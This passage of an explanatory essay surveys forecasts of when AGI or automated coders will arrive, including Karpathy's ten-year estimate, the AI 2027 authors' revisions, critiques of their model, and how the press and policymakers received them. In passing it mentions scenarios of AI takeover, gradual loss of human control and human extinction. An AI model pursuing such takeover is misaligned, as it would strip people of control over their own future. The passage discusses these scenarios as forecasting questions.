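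A march of nines is therefore compatible with the exponential growth in METR's time horizons. Tesla's two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months. At that rate, an agent's horizon would double every six to nine months, and METR's long-run doubling time was seven months. So Karpathy's experience at Tesla is no reason to expect the trend to slow. In 2026, horizons grew about tenfold in a year, equivalent to one nine, which was faster than Tesla's progress.

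The time it takes to build an employable agent then depends on how many nines of reliability the job needs. The table uses Toby Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure, and starts from o3's time horizon in April 2025. It shows when an agent could do an eight-hour task at each level of reliability.

| Success rate on an eight-hour task | Time horizon needed | Date if horizons double every 7 months | Date if they double every 4 months |
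|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53 hours | 2028 | around the end of 2026 |
| 99% | 550 hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| 99.9% | 5,500 hours | 2032 | 2029 |
| 99.99% | 55,000 hours | 2034 | 2030 |

A decade is about right for the last row at the slower pace, but that row requires an agent to fail only once in 10,000 days, which no employer expects of an intern. Because someone checks an intern's work, the comparison with self-driving doesn't fit Karpathy's own definition well. However, the half-life model may be too optimistic about high reliability. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data suggested that success falls off more slowly on long tasks, in which case agents fail more often on short ones than the model implies. With Hamilton's curve, 99% success on an eight-hour task would require a horizon of nearly five working years, which moves the second row to about 2032 or 2029.

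Karpathy thought that serious software needs the same care as driving, because one mistake could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that a person has a car accident about once every seven years, but that a coding agent, which writes constantly, would do seven years' worth of work much sooner. But Karpathy exempted what he calls vibe coding, where someone describes a program and lets the model write it, since little depends on the result.

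Patel also raised two objections to the self-driving analogy. First, he argued that much of the time spent on self-driving went into teaching cars to perceive the world and handle slightly unfamiliar situations. Language models can already do much of that, so moving them into a new kind of job might be like moving a finished car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thought models still had many gaps. Patel's second objection was that running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that software is "a million times easier" than anything physical.

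Mowshowitz agreed that self-driving had spread slowly, but he thought it was growing exponentially and was still too small for most people to notice. Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. Its weekly rides had been doubling about every six months, but they were still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion car trips Americans take each week.

### Why ten years

When Patel asked why he had chosen ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said the figure came from intuition. He had spent about 15 years in AI watching how people's predictions turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". He gave no separate estimate for memory, computer use or any other deficit. His arguments explain why he didn't expect an employable agent in 2026, but not why he expected one in 2035 rather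 than, say, 2029.

Karpathy came closest to giving an argument for the pace he predicted when Patel asked what models would look like in ten years. He had once rebuilt a 1989 neural network that reads handwritten digits, and applying 33 years of better algorithms to it halved its errors. To go further, he needed ten times more training data and much longer training. He concluded that no single ingredient dominates and that progress comes from improving everything by perhaps 20% at a time. He expected the next ten years to change AI about as much as the last ten.

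Mowshowitz objected mainly to that assumption. He thought it "rather crazy" to expect the decade after 2025 to look like the one before it, since investment was far larger than in 2015 and AI was already speeding up its own development. He also doubted that every ingredient has to improve, since developers can often make up for a weakness in one by spending more on another. A decade seemed to him an eternity to wait for useful agents. He found that timeline slow but less strange for full AGI, and wondered whether an agent had to be an AGI to meet Karpathy's definition.

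Karpathy's forecast may also be too late because he remembers mainly the predictions that failed. He recalled reputable people whose predictions had come true late or not at all. Mowshowitz agreed that there had always been people promising AGI in three years, but pointed out that AI had progressed much faster since 2018 than people in general had expected.

In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler (2025) argued that the definition of AGI Karpathy used is good for computer science but not the best for this debate. He also argued that people should look at whole AI systems, not only at the language models inside them. This matters for several of the deficits Karpathy sees in agents, because a system can keep notes, run tests and restart a failed attempt even if the model inside it never changes.

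Karpathy and Patel disagreed most about what would follow AGI. Karpathy expected economic growth to stay at about 2% a year, as it had through the arrival of computers and mobile phones, because new technology spreads gradually. Patel replied that AGI would be labour, more like adding billions of people than adding a new tool. Karpathy said that computers had replaced labour too, but that he was willing to be persuaded. His view of growth doesn't bear on when AGI will arrive, but it helps explain why his ten-year forecast sounded so calm, even though he also thought people would most likely lose control of AI gradually.

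After the interview, Karpathy wrote that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still quite optimistic compared with those of AI deniers and sceptics. Relative to a ten-year timeline, that ratio implies that partygoers expected AGI within one or two years. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought ten years should normally count as a very bullish timeline.

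### The change of mind in December 2025

Karpathy's view of coding agents changed after about ten weeks. In late December, after a new generation of agents had come out, he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy*, 2026). He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine everything that had appeared over the past year, and that his failure to do so was probably due to his own lack of skill. He compared the tools to alien technology that had come without a manual (Business Today, 2025).

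In January, according to The Decoder, Karpathy was programming mostly in English and noticed he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In another post that Willison quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and had basically worked since, with a number of caveats.

That makes the break sound sharper than it was. In October Karpathy had used these agents daily and called them impressive. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reports that he described the earlier ones as "kind of helpful" in April 2026, at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. But he was consistent in naming December as the tipping point, which he also did on a podcast in March, according to Fortune (2026).

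In March, Karpathy gave a coding agent a small language model and two days to improve the training code. Fortune reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. If the improvements contributed equally, each saved only about 0.6%, and 97% of the experiments led to nothing. But Karpathy had described AI research in October as work where many small gains add up, and the agent did this kind of work without supervision, although on a task where a computer could score every experiment.

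In October 2025, Patel had also asked Karpathy why he wasn't doing AI research. Karpathy answered that he didn't think he would uniquely improve what the AI companies were doing, and that he would rather work on education. He joined Anthropic on May 19, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. Seven months earlier, he had given AI's poor help with this kind of work as his reason for longer timelines.

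Wiblin describes all this as a complete reversal. That is right about coding agents, but Karpathy doesn't seem to have withdrawn the ten-year forecast or given a new date. His 2026 comments were mostly about programming. His write-up of the April talk, *Sequoia Ascent 2026*, says that "we have crossed a new threshold" and that language models are becoming a programmable layer for digital work. That describes a tool people build with, which is still far from an agent they could hire as a worker. The write-up's title also still includes the phrase "jagged intelligence".

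### The intern in December 2026

Karpathy's forecast was still unresolved by his own definition in December 2026. Agents could do much of what an employer wants from a programming intern, and often a good deal more. Outside programming, the trials in which AI ran a café or worked through a month of disorganised office files had gone badly. Even at OpenAI, people still often had to step in during longer tasks.

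Progress on the deficits Karpathy had listed was uneven. In coding, a lack of intelligence was no longer the obvious problem. Models still couldn't learn continually, and Patel still considered this a handicap. Perception and computer use had improved but weren't solved. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, by the end of 2027, which implies that it couldn't yet.

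Karpathy had also expected useful agents long before complete ones. His example was the call centre, where the work is digital and repetitive. He thought AI would take about 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, each of whom might supervise five AIs. The success of coding agents fits this gradual automation, so it doesn't refute the forecast, but he was wrong about how soon the first large step would come in the field he knew best.

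Karpathy's date of around 2035 was still within the range of informed opinion. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but Erdil also gave a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%.

Karpathy's forecast deserves less weight than it did in October 2025, though. The decade was an intuition, and the evidence he tied most directly to it was that AI couldn't help with original research code. By the following March, an agent was improving such code for two days without him. The remaining case for 2035 depends on reliability and learning from experience. METR's measurements suggest that reliability was improving faster than it had at Tesla, so learning from experience is the more serious obstacle.

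## How safety forecasters moved their own dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* publish new dates every few months and explain what changed, whereas Karpathy gave his ten-year forecast once and hasn't replaced it. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later. Most of the delay in their model came from correcting the model, not from AI doing worse than they had expected. By the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo had reversed nearly all of his change, and Lifland about half of his.

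### Kokotajlo and Lifland since *AI 2027*

By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a demanding definition. The AI Futures Project, their organisation, keeps a record of their medians:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a talk with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: errors in the model, METR's trial |
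| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| Summer 2026 | By early 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April | New ways of estimating the date |

Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out. Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the timelines model persuaded him, though he suspected the slowdown in pre-training had made him easier to persuade. In his entry for July, Lifland listed "downlift" as one of his reasons, presumably referring to METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers.

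These moves are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. In 2022 he moved it ten years closer, after AI did much better than he had expected on two benchmarks.

### titotal's criticism of the model

Within three months of the original model's release, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) went through its code and argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the evidence didn't support the model's structure.

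The main target was the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. One can write it as

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(−k)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the 10% reduction. The exponent k is ln 2 / −ln(1 − α), or about 6.6. The horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/α, or 45 months. H₀ doesn't appear in that expression, so on this curve superhuman coders arrive by then however bad today's AI is. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a difference of about 36 doublings. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

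titotal also found that the version labelled exponential wasn't exponential, because the code separately sped up research as AI improved. Run backwards, that part of the code implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred model began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering, but the code never used the fit. It used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement.

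METR's data at the time had only 11 points, so many curves could fit it. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that were almost indistinguishable on past data. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Six plausible stories about the same data put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

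Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model's typical output, and they dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. But they kept the curve because they thought tasks should eventually stop getting much harder as they get longer. Lifland thought that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seemed easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also thought a forecast should include every important factor, even when the only estimate is a guess. They first wrote that the criticism wouldn't move their median much, then crossed that out and wrote that it might.

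titotal was right that the data couldn't identify the curve. That is a reason for a wider forecast, though, and not necessarily for a later one. Most of titotal's six curves reach a superhuman coder within ten years, and titotal declined to offer an alternative date.

### When research gets harder

In December 2025 the two forecasters replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which still extends METR's trend but accounts more carefully for the effect of AI on AI research. With Lifland's best guesses for every input, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, if time horizons grew along the accelerating curve. The new model predicted December 2031.

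The biggest correction was to add diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. The old model inadvertently left this out. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled researchers' output, software progress would permanently be twice as fast.

Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms with 100 units of research, which takes its staff a year. Each further doubling takes 50% more research than the last. The company then gets an AI that makes its staff twice as productive.

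| Doubling of efficiency | Work needed | Months without AI | Months with AI | Months with AI in the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 150 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| Third | 225 | 27 | 13.5 | 6 |
| Total | | 57 | 28.5 | 18 |

The AI halves the time for every step, but by the third doubling the company is slower than it was before the AI arrived. To keep doubling its efficiency every six months, it would need AI help that grows by half each time. (The numbers are made up. In practice companies also hire more people and buy more chips, which has helped them keep up the pace so far.)

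Wiblin says this correction added one to two years. The AI Futures Project doesn't give it a separate figure, but it divides the five-year change as follows:

| What changed in the model | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches the level of a superhuman coder | About 2 years | Correction, including diminishing returns and a bug |
| Research needs chips for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year | Correction |
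| Leading companies' chips and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year | New projection |
| Time horizons grow differently | About 1 year | New estimates, with 0.6 years from new data |

The bug affected the model's estimate of how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder existed. In the old model, an AI halfway to a superhuman coder gave half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it three times as fast. The new model gives such an AI a much smaller speed-up. The bug accounts for about half of that difference, and a more cautious assumption accounts for the rest.

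New measurements of AI therefore account for only about an eighth of the five years. That share is doubtful, because it is based on horizons at 80% success and leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50%. titotal had criticised the part of the model that caused the largest delay, though for a different reason. The new version keeps the accelerating curve that titotal criticised most.

Kokotajlo's forecast still depended heavily on the assumed growth curve for time horizons. His median for an automated coder was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder. If he assumed steady exponential growth, the median moved to 2034. If he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, it moved back to 2030.

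Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland added about a year and a half to its date for an automated coder, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030, and he was glad he had. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. He kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

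### Earlier dates in 2026

In December, Kokotajlo thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep increasing RL so fast once it used most of their training computation. Ord's argument is similar. Kokotajlo wrote that he would move his date earlier if time horizons kept growing at their current pace, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026.

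In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. METR had measured the time horizons of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, or how long a task each could complete, and all three continued the fast trend that began in 2024. The forecasters had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

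This was mostly new evidence, though METR had also revised its set of tasks, and the revised set showed a faster trend. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years at 80% success to one year. At four months per doubling, that moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is more than a third of his total change. Lowering the requirement was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and someone equally impressed by Opus 4.6 could have left it at three years.

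The summer update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates only slightly but added two ways of estimating them. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simplest form, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so the wait for an automated coder is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

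where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would give and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The result depends heavily on u:

| Uplift in summer 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second trial | 3.7 years | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 1.8 years | Spring 2028 |
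| 4 | Anthropic's poll of its staff | 1.1 years | Autumn 2027 |

METR's first trial showed that programmers are bad at judging their own uplift from AI. Kokotajlo also took the doubling time largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He argued that if respondents consistently exaggerate, this would affect the level of uplift more than its growth rate. But the earlier survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, so the respondents to the two surveys may not be comparable.

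All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement and already knew roughly what date they believed in. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have picked inputs that favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his own figures for uplift.

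The same update clarified that the dates now assume companies go as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow them down. Someone who expects such an intervention should give a later date even if they agree with Kokotajlo about the technology.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have shared a model and the same evidence for over a year, but their forecast dates haven't moved much closer together. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland listed the current doubling time as one of their main disagreements, since he gives more weight to a return to the slower trend. When a reader of the summer update pointed out that their dates weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

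### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt, who had influenced Kokotajlo's change in August 2025, had just revised his own forecast after the release of GPT-5. He moved his median date for AI that fully automates AI research and development from about the start of 2032 to about the start of 2034. He also moved the date by which he gave it a 25% chance from about mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might make 2025 an exceptionally fast year. Progress on software tasks was somewhat faster than before, but no model brought a very large jump. GPT-5 was on the existing trend, as Wiblin points out, so it hardly counted as a failure. Greenblatt still lengthened his timeline because one of the ways AGI could have come early hadn't happened.

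Anthropic was still predicting extremely capable AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected this prediction to have clearly failed by the middle of that year. He did expect that by early 2027 AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering at AI companies. He also expected it to succeed more often than not at tasks that take a full day for a skilled engineer with little background knowledge of the task. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, so on METR's kind of task, AI reached the level in Greenblatt's second prediction at least half a year early.

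Greenblatt's later forecasts were correspondingly shorter. In April 2026 his median for AI that matches people at AI research was about 2031, earlier than his date at the start of 2025. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland. He added that his views weren't very stable on further thought, so a difference of a few months between two of his forecasts probably means little.

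### Erdil and Besiroglu

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, disagreed with all these dates. Patel interviewed them in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, under the title "AGI is still 30 years away". Their own timelines ran to 2045 or later.

They mainly argued that automating AI research wouldn't cause an explosion in progress. They thought new abilities had come mostly from enormous increases in computing power, and that clever ideas couldn't replace more chips, experiments and data. Companies could increase computing power by only a few more orders of magnitude before running into limits on money and energy. AI still lacked many of the abilities a worker needs, and they didn't expect that increase to provide all of them.

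The December 2025 model is somewhat closer to this view because it includes the supply of chips for experiments as a limit on research. That change added a year to the forecast rather than decades, so the disagreement is about how much the supply of chips slows research. If ten times as many researchers with the same chips would make only twice as much progress, automating the researchers matters much less than *AI 2027* supposed.

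They also disagreed about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can have long timelines without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, if they think the scores are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. The fast growth in METR's time horizons in early 2026 was therefore strong evidence of such progress on Lifland's view, but much weaker evidence on Erdil and Besiroglu's. Profitable businesses run entirely by AI would be a better test of their view.

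In late 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. That suggests he had moved his date earlier too, though the milestones may not be exactly the same.

### Metaculus and the receding date

Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. The date slipped 28 months in about a year, so the expected wait grew from six and a half years to nearly eight.

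Part of this 28-month shift could have happened without any bad news. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, each year without it would move the median a year later, which would explain 12 of those months. But hardly anyone expected AGI in 2025, so its absence that year should have moved the date by much less than 12 months. Most of the change probably came from the disappointments Wiblin describes, such as reasoning models whose skill didn't carry over to messy tasks. The group of forecasters may also have changed by the end of the year.

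Such figures depend heavily on the definition. The Metaculus forecast is for when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, so a system kept secret doesn't count. The AI Futures Project cites an average of several Metaculus and Manifold forecasts from about the same time, which gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, more than three years earlier. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation, a gap of 69 years between achievements that sound almost the same. A change of two years therefore means something only if the same people are answering the same question.

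### Planning for a range of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that the width of a forecast may matter more than its median, and that plans should take the whole range of dates seriously. The forecasts in this debate were wide. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance that dramatic change would begin by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050.

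A small change of mind can move the median of a wide forecast by years. Wiblin expects the years from 2028 to 2032 to be decisive, because by then AI will use so much of the world's chip supply that its computing power can't keep growing as fast. A forecaster who agrees might give AGI a 52% chance by the end of 2031 and another 2 percentage points each year after that, which puts the median in 2031. If disappointing news lowers the 52% to 44%, the median moves to the end of 2034. This would make headlines as a three-year delay, even though the forecaster's estimate fell by only 8 percentage points and they still think AGI by the end of 2031 is nearly as likely as not.

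Someone deciding how urgently to prepare should look at the early part of the range. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, but a 10% chance by mid-2027 is enough to justify preparing at once. A government that saw a 10% chance of a pandemic within 18 months wouldn't wait for the median date to order vaccines.

The late part of the range matters for slow projects, such as training new researchers or building an institution. In the summer update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. On those odds, a project that starts in late 2026 and takes eight years has about a one in five chance of finishing before an automated coder arrives. If it would be useless after that, it is a better choice than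 a quick project that would help either way only if finishing in time would do more than five times as much good. Some slow projects may do that much good, especially if few people are working on them because most others are preparing for 2028.

One person can't prepare equally well for 2028 and 2045, but a field can divide the work. People who could contribute soon can focus on early dates, while students and founders of new institutions take on longer projects. This division wouldn't have changed much when Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back.

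## How the longer forecasts were received and later revised

Few people outside the field saw the probability distributions behind the longer forecasts. Most heard that a founder of OpenAI had said AGI was ten years away, or that *AI 2027* had postponed its date, and some concluded that AGI was no longer worth worrying about. Hardly any of the forecasters meant that. By the summer of 2026, several of them had revised their dates again, this time to earlier ones.

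### Inside the AI safety community

Ord's essays on reinforcement learning (RL) and inference started a long discussion on the EA Forum in October 2025, partly about why nobody had made his argument sooner. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, thought it a bad sign that one of the few philosophers in the field was spending his time on forecasting, which plenty of other people could do. Yarrow Bouchard replied that if the scaling of language models was coming to an end, this might be the most important fact about AI. Bouchard wasn't surprised that people who feared AGI soon had missed it, because they tended to look only for signs that it was coming, but found it odder that stock analysts and journalists had missed it too.

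Ord thought people at the AI companies had probably worked out much of it, but he too was puzzled that nobody else had. He was splitting his research time about evenly between these essays and more philosophical work, which he suspected was more important.

The charge of bias is only partly fair. In the months before this discussion, METR had published its finding that AI slowed programmers down, Kokotajlo and Lifland had paid a critic for finding mistakes in their model, and Greenblatt had moved his forecast date later by two years. In the cost argument, the community made the opposite mistake and overstated the evidence for longer timelines. Ord had described his evidence that agents were getting more expensive as moderate. Less than two months later, Wiblin told his listeners that costs had grown exponentially along with time horizons. Redwood Research's analysis then found no such trend.

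*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* argued against the forecasters by pointing to their own revisions, saying that AI 2027 "was actually AI 2028" and had now become AI 2029. The essay accepted that people can reasonably postpone a forecast, but treated repeated postponement as a reason to rethink everything from the beginning. That is good advice for someone who only moves their date later, but it fits Kokotajlo less well, since his median moved about 40 years closer between 2018 and 2025 and moved closer again in 2026.

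Helen Toner had already pointed out how much the meaning of "long" had changed. In an April 2025 essay, shared on the EA Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, she cites a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to justify a more than 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. People with short timelines then said that it might come within 10 or 20 years, so the world should start preparing. People with long timelines answered that there was no sign of it coming in the next 30 years, so preparing would be a waste of time. Many of the sceptics now expect it in 10 or 20 years, the same range once used to argue for preparing, though they still disagree with people who predict 2028.

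One commenter objected that timelines had shortened only among the people Toner knew in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that people in tech might know just as little about physics.

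Ord published his own forecast in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecast when AI would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be able to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. So although he had done the most to collect evidence for longer timelines, he still saw about a one in five chance of such AI within five years.

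Ord also warned against summing up a forecast with one year, because most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expected the complaints to start in 2027, because so many news outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, and he worried that people working on AI risk would lose influence if the public decided they had been wrong. A reply to the EA Forum version of *Broad Timelines* agreed with much of this but argued that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because a world where AI arrives soon is more dangerous and also more like today's, which makes it easier to know what would help.

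### What the headlines made of it

Karpathy's interview got the most attention. In *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away". Roytburg also quoted the head of a prediction-market company, who wrote that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

Neither quite matches what Karpathy said. A decade was his central guess, not a minimum. He was also discussing when an AI agent could replace an employee, not whether AI companies are worth their share price. A company can earn a lot from tools that people still have to supervise. Roytburg did report, further down, that Karpathy considered ten years a bullish forecast.

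*OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) came closer to Karpathy's view, because its headline was about agents and the article mentioned the value of incremental work. The newsletter Understanding AI also represented him well. Its author had just been to a conference full of people who expected AGI soon, and liked the interview because Karpathy seemed frustrated with both extremes. The author thought AI was impressive, would keep improving and would probably make money, but wasn't close to human-level intelligence.

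The revisions to *AI 2027* had a worse reception. Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI back by about two years, and human extinction was one of the scenario's two endings. The Guardian's headline, which Wiblin lists among his sources, was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", which makes it sound as if Kokotajlo had set a date for human extinction and then postponed it. *AI 2027* contributed to some of the confusion because its title named a year earlier than its authors' medians. When Kokotajlo explained that their timelines had been longer than 2027 even when they published, an OpenAI employee known as Roon replied "bro what", as Transformer recorded in its list of the year's worst takes.

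Readers also misread work on the other side of the debate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* less than two weeks after *AI 2027*. It describes AI as a tool with large but manageable effects, like the internet, but readers cited it as proof that AI was stupid and wouldn't do anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that "normal" didn't mean trivial, and later wrote that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things "would not be normal at all".

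METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers by 19%, was also easy to misuse. METR had expressly declined to claim that AI slows most programmers, so anyone who used the result to dismiss AI in general was ignoring that limit. According to Wiblin, by January 2026 a story was circulating among journalists and academics that GPT-5 had been a massive failure, that progress had more or less stopped and that AI didn't make people more productive. The trial looks like good evidence for the last claim if METR's limit is left out.

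The press sometimes asked the forecasters what they thought. MIT Technology Review ran *Hype Correction*, a package of articles about resetting expectations for AI, because people had begun to doubt that AI was improving life and to suspect a bubble. The package included Garrison Lovely's interviews with Toner, Kokotajlo, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and others who worry about AI. They were still worried. Lovely announced the piece in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

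### GPT-5 and the White House

Disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, entered policy discussions in Washington within days. On the Saturday after the release, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

*David Sacks is correct* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the full post. Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, five American companies had models of similar ability, kept overtaking one another and were starting to specialise. Models also couldn't set their own goals, and people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. He therefore considered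 predictions of mass job losses as overhyped as AGI itself, but added that the race was highly dynamic and that this could change. Marginal Revolution was pleased with GPT-5 but agreed that it didn't support the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian.

Sacks based his argument on competition between AI companies and used none of the evidence about costs, RL or programmers' productivity. The prediction he tested wasn't yet due. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will take off in 2027, once AI has taken over much of AI research, which is compatible with five companies having similar models in August 2025. The similarity does count against the view that one company had already gained a permanent lead.

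Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz compared this to hearing in 1906 that the risk of a great war was growing, and deciding in 1911 that it had been a false alarm. He agreed with Krishnan if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But GPT-5 was far better than the original GPT-4, even though OpenAI had built it to be cheap to run and hadn't made it much bigger. People hadn't noticed the jump because the company had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between. Rob Miles, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI had overhyped the model and messed up the launch, but that GPT-5's performance was on the existing trend.

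Mowshowitz also replied to Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models. In a New York Times essay headlined "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking", Marcus had called on governments to rethink policies based on inflated expectations. Mowshowitz pointed out that Marcus himself expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years, which few readers would have guessed from the article. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blames talk of imminent AGI for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. But he also thinks the risks are real, wants society to work much harder on safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years isn't much time.

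The critics were right about some of the short forecasts. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz estimated that AI was writing about 40% of code that autumn, and 20% to 25% of the code that people actually used. He thought people should trust Anthropic's forecasts somewhat less as a result. He was also surprised that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, still thought at the end of August that powerful AI could be ready by the end of 2026.

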